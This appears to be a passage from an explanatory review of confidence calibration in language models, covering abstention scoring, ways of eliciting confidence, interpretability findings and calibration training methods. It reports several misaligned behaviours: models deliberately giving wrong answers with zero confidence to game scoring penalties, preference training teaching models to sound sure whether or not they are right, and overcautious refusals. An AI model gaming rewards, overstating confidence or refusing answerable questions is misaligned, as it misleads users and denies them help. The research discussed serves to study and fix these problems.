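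In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so models have probably improved more since spring than the scores show.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but ranks third on net score. Its accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left only 10% unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right, 5% wrong, and more than a third unanswered or partly answered. If the penalty for each wrong answer were 3 points, Fable's score would fall to about 2 and Carbon's to about 45. Fable would score higher than Carbon only if the penalty were less than about half a point.

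### The cost of declining too often

Declining a question wastes a right answer whenever the model would have answered correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining scores 0, a model that declines a question it is 95% likely to get right gives up 0.8 points on average. It loses the same amount on average by answering a question it is only 55% likely to get right.

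Some measures don't penalize unnecessary refusals. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. A model that declines everything has a rate of zero. In mid-2026, the lowest rate listed was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score. AbstentionBench avoids this problem by including answerable questions and measuring how many of a model's refusals were justified, and it found that most were.

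Declining can also have a downside, such as taking up the time of a specialist who has to step in. If declining loses *d* points, the threshold falls to (*L* − *d*)/(1 + *L*). For example, if an error loses 3 points and declining loses 1, the model should answer at any confidence above 50% instead of 75%. Models can be too cautious even when the prompt tells them to answer at low confidence. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions after being told to answer whenever its confidence was above 10%.

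## What does a language model's stated confidence reflect, and how accurate is it?

An assistant can decline the right questions only if it has a useful confidence score. Researchers get scores from language models in four main ways. They ask the model for a number, read the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its answer, ask it whether the answer is true, or sample several answers and measure how often they agree. These methods measure different things and can give very different scores for the same answer.

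### Four scores for one question

Suppose a user asks a model ten times in which year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, starting a new conversation each time. The model answers 1932, which is correct, six times, 1930 three times and 1934 once. The four scores might look like this:

| Answer | Share of the ten samples | Token probability | Probability of "True" | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
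| 1932 | 60% | 58% | 80% | 95% |
| 1930 | 30% | 27% | 65% | 92% |
| 1934 | 10% | 9% | 40% | 90% |

A language model's answers to the same question vary because it gives a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The share of sampled answers that agree measures how consistently the model produces an answer, so a mistake it repeats every time scores 100%. Sampling also takes several times as much computation as answering once.

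The token probability comes from the model's own calculations, so the user needs only one answer to get it. When the answer is just a year, the share of answers giving that year would approach this probability if the user kept asking the same question. When answers can be longer, the same year can appear in different wordings, and "1932", "in 1932" and "it opened in March 1932" each have their own probability. All three can be low even if the model never gives a different year.

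To get the third score, often called P(True), the researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". The model judges each answer separately, so the scores for competing answers don't have to add up to 100%, and in this example they add up to 185%.

Stated confidence is the easiest kind to get, since any model can write a number, but the numbers don't have to be consistent with each other. Here they add up to 277%, and the number for the right year is barely different from those for the wrong ones.

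### Which method works best?

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared these methods on several models. They also scored hedging words such as "probably", using a small model trained to convert a hedged sentence to a number. The results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, include two sets of short factual questions:

| Source of the score | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | PopQA: ECE | PopQA: AUROC |
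|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Token probabilities | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| P(True) | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Hedging words, ordinary prompt | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Hedging words, prompt asks for hedging | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

Agreement among samples had the lowest calibration error on both sets, but token probabilities ranked the PopQA answers slightly better. P(True) was close to useless for this model.

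Other studies rank the methods differently, partly because researchers take the measurements differently. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. Across five open models and four sets of questions, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. The token score did worse, at 0.57, when only the question came before the answer. It did better, at 0.76, when the answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

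Changing the prompt changed whether stated confidence or token probabilities had the higher AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only clear differences. There were also 8 reversals in calibration error. Most of the shift in AUROC came from adding an instruction to give only a short guess. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a plain question in a full sentence, so the probability of a bare answer partly measures the model's style. The average token score was 0.15 after the plain question and 0.73 after the full prompt. A comparison of stated confidence with token probabilities therefore means little unless the researchers report the exact prompt used for each.

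### Does stated confidence come from an internal signal?

A language model could work out its confidence only when someone asks for it, or it could already have assessed its answer by then. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested which happens, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The researchers gave the model a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a line break and a request to rate its confidence, in that order.

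A language model calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, for each position in the text, using only that position and the ones before it. The activations at the line break therefore can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later.

The researchers copied the activations at the line break from a question with low stated confidence to one with high stated confidence. The second question's rating fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Copying in the other direction raised the rating. The same change one token later had no such effect. Gemma had therefore computed something about its confidence by the end of its answer and used it later to write the rating.

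The researchers also tested which parts of the text Gemma's rating draws on. With a short prompt, they stopped the position where Gemma writes its rating from drawing on the line break. This changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% when they blocked a neighbouring position as a control. Blocking access to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. Gemma therefore seems to retrieve a stored assessment instead of reading the answer again.

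This assessment reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer began, where Gemma chooses its first token, had no effect on the rating. The researchers found similar patterns in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and partly in a reasoning model.

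A stored assessment can still be a poor guide to accuracy. In the main experiment, Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the average token probability.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's activations. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another predicted its stated confidence. Both worked well, and for Qwen2.5-7B the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy.

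The weights of the two probes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Miao and Ungar conclude that the models' activations contain good information about their accuracy, but that the models don't use it when they state their confidence. The angle alone doesn't prove this, because two perpendicular probes can still give correlated outputs if the activations they read tend to rise and fall together.

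A second test measured how the model's average activations differed between high and low confidence, and between high and low accuracy, then compared the directions of the two differences. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it also solved the problem in the same reply, they were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

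Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to calculate what the stated confidence should be for each question, and added a vector to the model's activations to push its rating towards that value. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral-7B, from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. Like SimpleFold's confidence module, the probe is trained on measured errors and estimates them from a model that has already been trained. It needs labelled answers and access to the activations, and this version also needs a separate run to produce the rating.

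Both studies found that stated confidence corresponds to something inside the model that researchers can change directly. Kumaran and colleagues describe it as a rich evaluation of the answer, while Miao and Ungar describe a signal almost separate from accuracy. The set-ups could explain much of the difference. Gemma rated an answer it had already given, but Miao and Ungar's much smaller models rated their chances before solving the problem, so they had no answer to evaluate. The findings are also compatible, since a model can retrieve a stored assessment that is only loosely related to whether the answer is right.

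*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that stated confidence also reflects whether a model would commit to its answer. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

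This could happen even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, because a model that chose by applying a cut-off to its estimate would make choices that closely matched it. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that don't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66.

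Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect both evidence about the answer and the model's general tendency to stand by its answers. Token probabilities are less informative for reasoning models, because the probability of a final token captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning. For these models, stated confidence ranked answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons.

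Other work finds more information about correctness inside models than in their output. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes separated correct from incorrect statements with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97, while P(True) and a sampling method reached only 0.44 to 0.64. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes probes that reached 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. These comparisons favour probes because researchers fit them to labelled answers, while the model states its confidence without such labels.

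### "Probably" and "I think"

Users rarely ask for a percentage, so most of the uncertainty they see is expressed in words. A model could use these words differently from people and still be informative, as long as it used each one consistently.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether phrases such as "I think" reliably reflect a model's internal confidence, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They took a model's confidence in a sentence to be the share of its other sampled answers that didn't contradict it, then averaged this confidence for each phrase on each set of questions. If sentences with "I think" averaged 70% on one set, they checked whether the average was also 70% on the others.

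The average for a phrase such as "likely" was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from other sets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a user who learned what GPT-5 means by "likely" in one subject could be misled in another.

Most models kept phrases in roughly the same order of confidence across subjects, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between subjects for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges is therefore more informative than whether it says "probably" or "perhaps". These results concern agreement with the model's own samples, which can all be wrong.

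When Tao and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to hedge if it was uncertain, its wording became a better guide to whether its SimpleQA answers were correct. The ECE of its wording fell from 0.48 to 0.34, and the AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.81. The wording then ranked answers about as well as the model's stated numbers did, though its calibration error was still large.

### ConfidenceBench: calibration on 200 private questions

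ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 50 questions of each of four types. Spatial questions describe physical situations, such as a marble in an upturned mug with a hole in it. Mathematics questions require calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer. The answer to each word-lookup question is a specific word in a well-known book. Unknowable questions are about things like the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

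The researchers wrote the questions and kept them private so that models couldn't have seen them in training. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%. This benchmark is harsher than it sounds, because a random guesser is usually wrong, and it is easy to predict that a random guess will fail. A fairer comparison, in the last column below, is the *a*(1 − *a*) that a model would score by stating its overall accuracy *a* every time:

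| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
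| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Only the models in the bottom five rows missed the 0.1875 mark. Two of them still did better than they would have by always stating their average accuracy, and two did about the same or slightly worse. The fifth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did much worse. Nearly all its scores were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right. It was one of the newer models, so a recent release date doesn't ensure good calibration.

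The stronger models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They usually stated 25% confidence, which is correct for a pure guess, but they were right much more often than that, probably because some options were more plausible than others. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

A single volunteer can't represent people in general, and a minute per question with a search engine is an unusual test. The ranking also mixes calibration with willingness to answer, because the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer in almost 19% of cases. Most refusals across the benchmark came from word-lookup questions, often because of copyright.

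### Newer models and agents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released new models since this test, but developers rarely publish calibration results for them. Scale AI's leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, ranks models by accuracy but also reports a calibration error based on their stated confidence.

Some of the most recent results for named models come from a test of agents, which use tools to complete a task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models from six companies a folder of invented financial documents and asked them 41 questions, three times each. One version of the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and the other added many irrelevant ones. Most of the models also took a simpler quiz on reading charts.

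| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: average confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: accuracy | Claude Fable 5: average confidence | Claude Fable 5: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 98% | 97% | 89% | 97% |
| Relevant documents only | 98% | 83% | 92% | 89% |
| Full folder | 98% | 79% | 88% | 81% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on the chart questions, but only because its stated confidence of 98% happened to be close to its accuracy there. It stated about the same confidence on the document questions, where it was wrong much more often.

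Fable 5's stated confidence was below its accuracy on the charts and much closer to it on the documents. Its scores also varied more, though the variation was not always useful. Given only the relevant documents, it was right 95% of the time when it stated at least 90% confidence, but only 65% of the time when it stated between 80% and 89%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence also failed to reflect how many steps a question required. Given only the relevant documents, the model correctly answered all the questions designed to need two linked lookups and two-thirds of those designed to need five. Its stated confidence was at least 90% every time. Errors build up over linked lookups, so if each of five has a 95% chance of success and they fail independently, the final answer has only a 77% chance of being right. A confidence score based only on how clear the last step looks would leave out most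 of that risk.

These figures are approximate. With only 41 separate questions, an accuracy of 83% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". These grading errors make the models look more overconfident than they were. Sánchez initially found that 72% of wrong answers in the full folder had a stated confidence of at least 80%. A provisional regrading reduced this to about 50%.

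GPT-5.6 Sol was far more overconfident about open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the model's Ultra version to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, with search tools and several copies running in parallel. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or had no clear true-or-false statement, which left 87.

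The model's stated probabilities for the 87 problems averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time and the 0.093 by stating the true success rate of 10%. The probabilities still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. The ranking would have helped a mathematician decide where to start.

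The researchers chose problems by their estimated chances of being solved, which probably made the overconfidence worse because it favours problems whose chances the model overestimates. The model also had to predict the result before attempting the problem, which is harder than judging a finished answer. In several cases it treated a promising simplification as a nearly complete proof.

### Long answers

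Most calibration tests use short answers because a grader can mark them right or wrong. Long answers are harder to grade, and the meaning of a single confidence score is often unclear. If an answer contains 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, then 95% of the claims should be true on average, but the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. A model that states 95% confidence could therefore be well calibrated if the score means the expected share of true claims, but badly overconfident if it means the chance that the whole answer is correct. A useful prompt would specify one of these meanings or ask for a score for each claim.

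Claims in the same answer can also differ greatly in reliability. Sánchez, who prepared his paper with Fable 5's help, received replies that combined accurate tables of results with three false or unsupported claims about the study's design, all with the same tone and apparent confidence. One case can't establish an error rate, but a single score for the whole reply could not have shown which parts to check. Cherian and colleagues did produce calibrated probabilities for whole medical answers, but these came from a method fitted to labelled claims, not from the model's own statements.

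### How ordinary training can harm calibration

A language model first learns to predict text, using the same cross-entropy loss as AlphaFold's confidence head. This loss is a proper scoring rule, so it favours token probabilities that match how often each continuation appears. Consistent with this, early studies found token probabilities well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions (including Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, as cited by Kumaran and colleagues).

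Developers then train the model further to turn it into an assistant. One common method rewards it for correct answers. Suppose a model thinks an answer is 60% likely to be A and 40% likely to be B, and both estimates are right. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it is correct with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

Suppose a model is asked a question to which answer A is 60% likely to be right. If training rewards only correct answers, always answering A earns the most reward, so training pushes the model's probability of A towards 100%. The token probability is then no longer a calibrated estimate. Agreement among samples isn't either, because all the samples are now A. Stated confidence has no effect on this reward, so training does not correct a number that is too high.

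Preference training can directly raise a model's stated confidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind people prefer. If they prefer answers that sound sure, and often can't tell when those answers are wrong, the model learns to sound sure whether or not it is right.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained with RLHF, though it was still too high when the researchers simply asked for a number. This fits the idea that later training had damaged the token probabilities. Evidence from 2026 suggests that such training doesn't erase the useful information. Miao and Ungar report that instruction-tuned models were more overconfident than their base models, but vectors taken from the base models could still raise and lower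 the tuned models' stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a compact circuit in the models it studied and reports that adjusting this circuit substantially improved calibration.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on ConfidenceBench, so ordinary training doesn't always produce severe overconfidence. More reasoning may also make stated confidence more accurate. GPT-5's Brier score (lower is better) on that benchmark fell from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but didn't improve further at the high setting. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of right-or-wrong rewards, because the models differ in many other ways.

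### Suggestibility and competing answers

Asking a model how likely a claim is may also cause overconfidence, because including the claim in the prompt may itself raise the model's confidence in it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* calls this effect suggestibility and finds that it is stronger for claims on which the model's accuracy is low. A model with little information about a subject may give high confidence to whichever answer is in the prompt.

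Kim and Kang found that when they gave models an answer and asked only for its probability, the models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

The proposed correction, called DINCO, has the model produce alternative answers and rate each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total. Suppose a model gives 95% to the claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. Asked separately, it gives 90% to 1930 and 85% to 1934. At most one of these can be true, but the ratings add up to 270%. The corrected confidence in 1932 is

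95 / (95 + 90 + 85) = 35%.

If the model had known the date and given the alternatives 3% and 2%, the corrected score would have stayed at 95%. The first rating was the same in both cases, and only the ratings of the alternatives differed. The division makes sense only when no two of the answers can both be true. A high rating for "the early 1930s", for example, would be no reason to doubt 1932.

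DINCO combines this corrected score with agreement among sampled answers. The two can catch different problems, since a model might give the same answer every time but also accept competing answers when shown them. DINCO with 10 runs of the model outperformed agreement alone with 100. Its scores were also less concentrated near the top of the scale, which makes it easier to set a threshold for declining to answer. It requires no labelled answers or access to the model's internal calculations, but a user has to pay for the extra runs every time.

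## Can training make a language model's confidence accurate?

Rewarding a language model only for correct answers does not reward it for stating its confidence accurately, so developers have to train for that too. They can make the reward depend on the confidence number the model writes, or they can train a separate score taken from the network's internal calculations, as AlphaFold's developers did. Both approaches greatly improve calibration on questions like those used in training, but they work less well on unfamiliar questions.

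### Adding the Brier penalty to the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence *r* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *r*)² and a wrong one earns −*r*².

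If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²] = *p*² − (*r* − *p*)².

The last term is zero when the model reports *r* = *p*, so honest reporting gives the highest expected reward. That reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Switching from an answer with a 60% chance of being right to one with a 70% chance raises the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.49.

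The Brier penalty alone would be a bad reward, because a model could get the best possible score, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. This would reward useless answers with perfectly calibrated confidence. A model that gives its best answer, has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence would score only −0.24 on average. Adding the point for correctness raises that average to 0.36, while the answer that is certain to be wrong still scores 0.

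The size of the penalty also matters. The logarithmic penalty, −ln *r* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *r*) for a wrong one, is also a proper scoring rule. But if a developer subtracts it from one point for a correct answer, a model that honestly reports a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 it would score for a deliberate error reported with zero confidence. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for any bounded proper scoring rule, as long as the reward for correctness is large enough.

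### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

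| Reward in training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness must have stated close to 100% confidence almost every time, since its accuracy and its calibration error on HotpotQA add up to 100%. The Brier penalty nearly eliminated that error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the unfamiliar sets, the penalty halved the original model's calibration error, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at about 21 points.

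The written analysis made the model's confidence more accurate, though the reward helped more. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other sets. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The trained model's confidence was also more consistent. On HotpotQA, its confidence in different answers to the same question added up to about 100%, as it should when only one can be right. On unfamiliar questions the total was often higher, so the model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

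Training on mathematics gave a similar result. ECE fell to 0.10, compared with 0.26 for correctness-only training, and accuracy was almost the same. A variant first learned from 500 examples that included analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It had the best calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, but its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones was 44%, compared with 51% without this first step. The researchers suspect that the step made the model forget some of what it knew.

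### Do models learn to answer wrongly on purpose?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether the incentive to give wrong answers matters in practice. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing passages, split by difficulty, and on the medium questions from DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems:

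| Reward in training | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

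Doubling the Brier penalty makes it worthwhile for a model to answer wrong on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic penalty, the threshold is about 65%. The larger relative losses on harder questions fit this explanation. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

The incentive doesn't always have this effect. On the original HotpotQA questions, doubling the penalty left accuracy at 65%, about the same as training for correctness alone. Doubling the penalty also did little harm on the hard questions of another mathematics collection, although the model got only about a third of them right. Tan and colleagues don't establish when a model will learn the trick in training.

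A developer can also keep the logarithmic penalty but make it smaller. With the penalty at about a fifth of its original size, a model earns more reward by deliberately answering wrong only when its chance of being right is around 1% or less. The model's accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained only for correctness.

### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Another way to remove the incentive is to reward only the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, treats that answer as fixed, and then applies the logarithmic reward to the confidence the model states on a scale from 0 to 10. The model can't raise its reward by choosing a worse answer, so the reward doesn't need to include a point for correctness.

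Training Llama 3 8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA lowered its ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Before training, the model nearly always stated a confidence of 8 or higher. Afterwards it used much more of the scale.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On common-sense questions, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE stayed at about 0.29.

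Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do without reinforcement learning. At the point where the model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to every number from 0 to 100. If *q*ᵢ is the probability of writing *i*, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

Σ *q*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/100)².

This loss is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might write, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing 90 and a 40% chance of writing 50. If its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.59. The expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the whole-number percentage closest to the true probability that its answer is correct.

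Training on 2,000 HotpotQA questions took four minutes on four graphics processors. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA, and from 0.28 to 0.11 on average over five question sets. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the set. The method worked much less well for Qwen2.5-7B, whose ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.63 to 0.42.

Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate answers from GPT-4o, whose weights they couldn't change. Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. A developer can therefore get better confidence scores for a closed model by training a smaller open one to judge its answers.

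### Why trained models keep using the same few numbers

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence scores that the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, measured which scores three open models wrote before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%, and the models also gave high confidence to wrong answers.

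This makes overconfidence hard to correct. If a model writes number *i* with probability πᵢ, the training signal for that number is

πᵢ × (expected reward for writing *i* − average reward).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 95% as its confidence on 99 out of 100 attempts and 30% on the other one. Under the Brier penalty, the expected reward is −0.63 for writing 95% and −0.21 for writing 30%. Writing 30% is better, but the model does it so rarely that the training signal in its favour is only 0.004. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the signal would be about 25 times as strong.

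When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model changed how often it gave each of the few confidence scores it used most, but it did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

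The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary training on examples before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the percentage of the 50 answers that were right and its own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 40 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 90% and the wrong ones 40%. The training examples include equal numbers of answers at each target value, so the model learns to use the whole scale. The model learns the target confidence for every answer but imitates the reasoning only for correct ones.

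The researchers tried this first step with five reinforcement learning methods. ECE and AUROC improved for all five on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, and average accuracy did not fall. With Damani and colleagues' reward, ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on eight unfamiliar sets. But CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered AUROC on the unfamiliar sets from the original model's 0.66 to 0.61.

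### Asking for confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and a reward based only on the answer will then encourage high confidence. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for two numbers, its confidence in the reasoning and its confidence in the answer. They add two penalties to Damani and colleagues' reward, one for a difference between the two numbers when the answer is right, and one for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

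For Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics, this lowered ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.22 to 0.17 and raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69. Accuracy on those questions was 52%, about the same as before any reinforcement learning, whereas training for correctness alone had lowered it to 47%.

With the extra penalties, honest reporting no longer earns quite the highest reward. If both penalties have a weight of 0.5, the model earns the most by reporting about 54% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so part of the improvement in ECE may come from this incentive to report lower confidence. Lowering every score uniformly would not explain the rise in AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

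### Taking the score from the network

All the methods described so far train the model to write its confidence as a number in text. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that this has two drawbacks. The first is that the model picks the number at random from its probabilities. If it writes 70% on half its attempts and 90% on the other half, its expected Brier penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 80%. A model can avoid this extra penalty by always writing the same number for a given answer. The second drawback is that the trained models they examined used only a handful of numbers for all their answers.

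The other drawback of reinforcement learning is that its training signal is much noisier than a gradient. The number the model picks can't change by a small amount, so it has no gradient, and training has to try different numbers and compare their rewards. ConfTuner avoids this problem by calculating the loss from the probabilities of all the numbers, though the user still receives only one of them.

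Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has written its answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, the score is

P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)].

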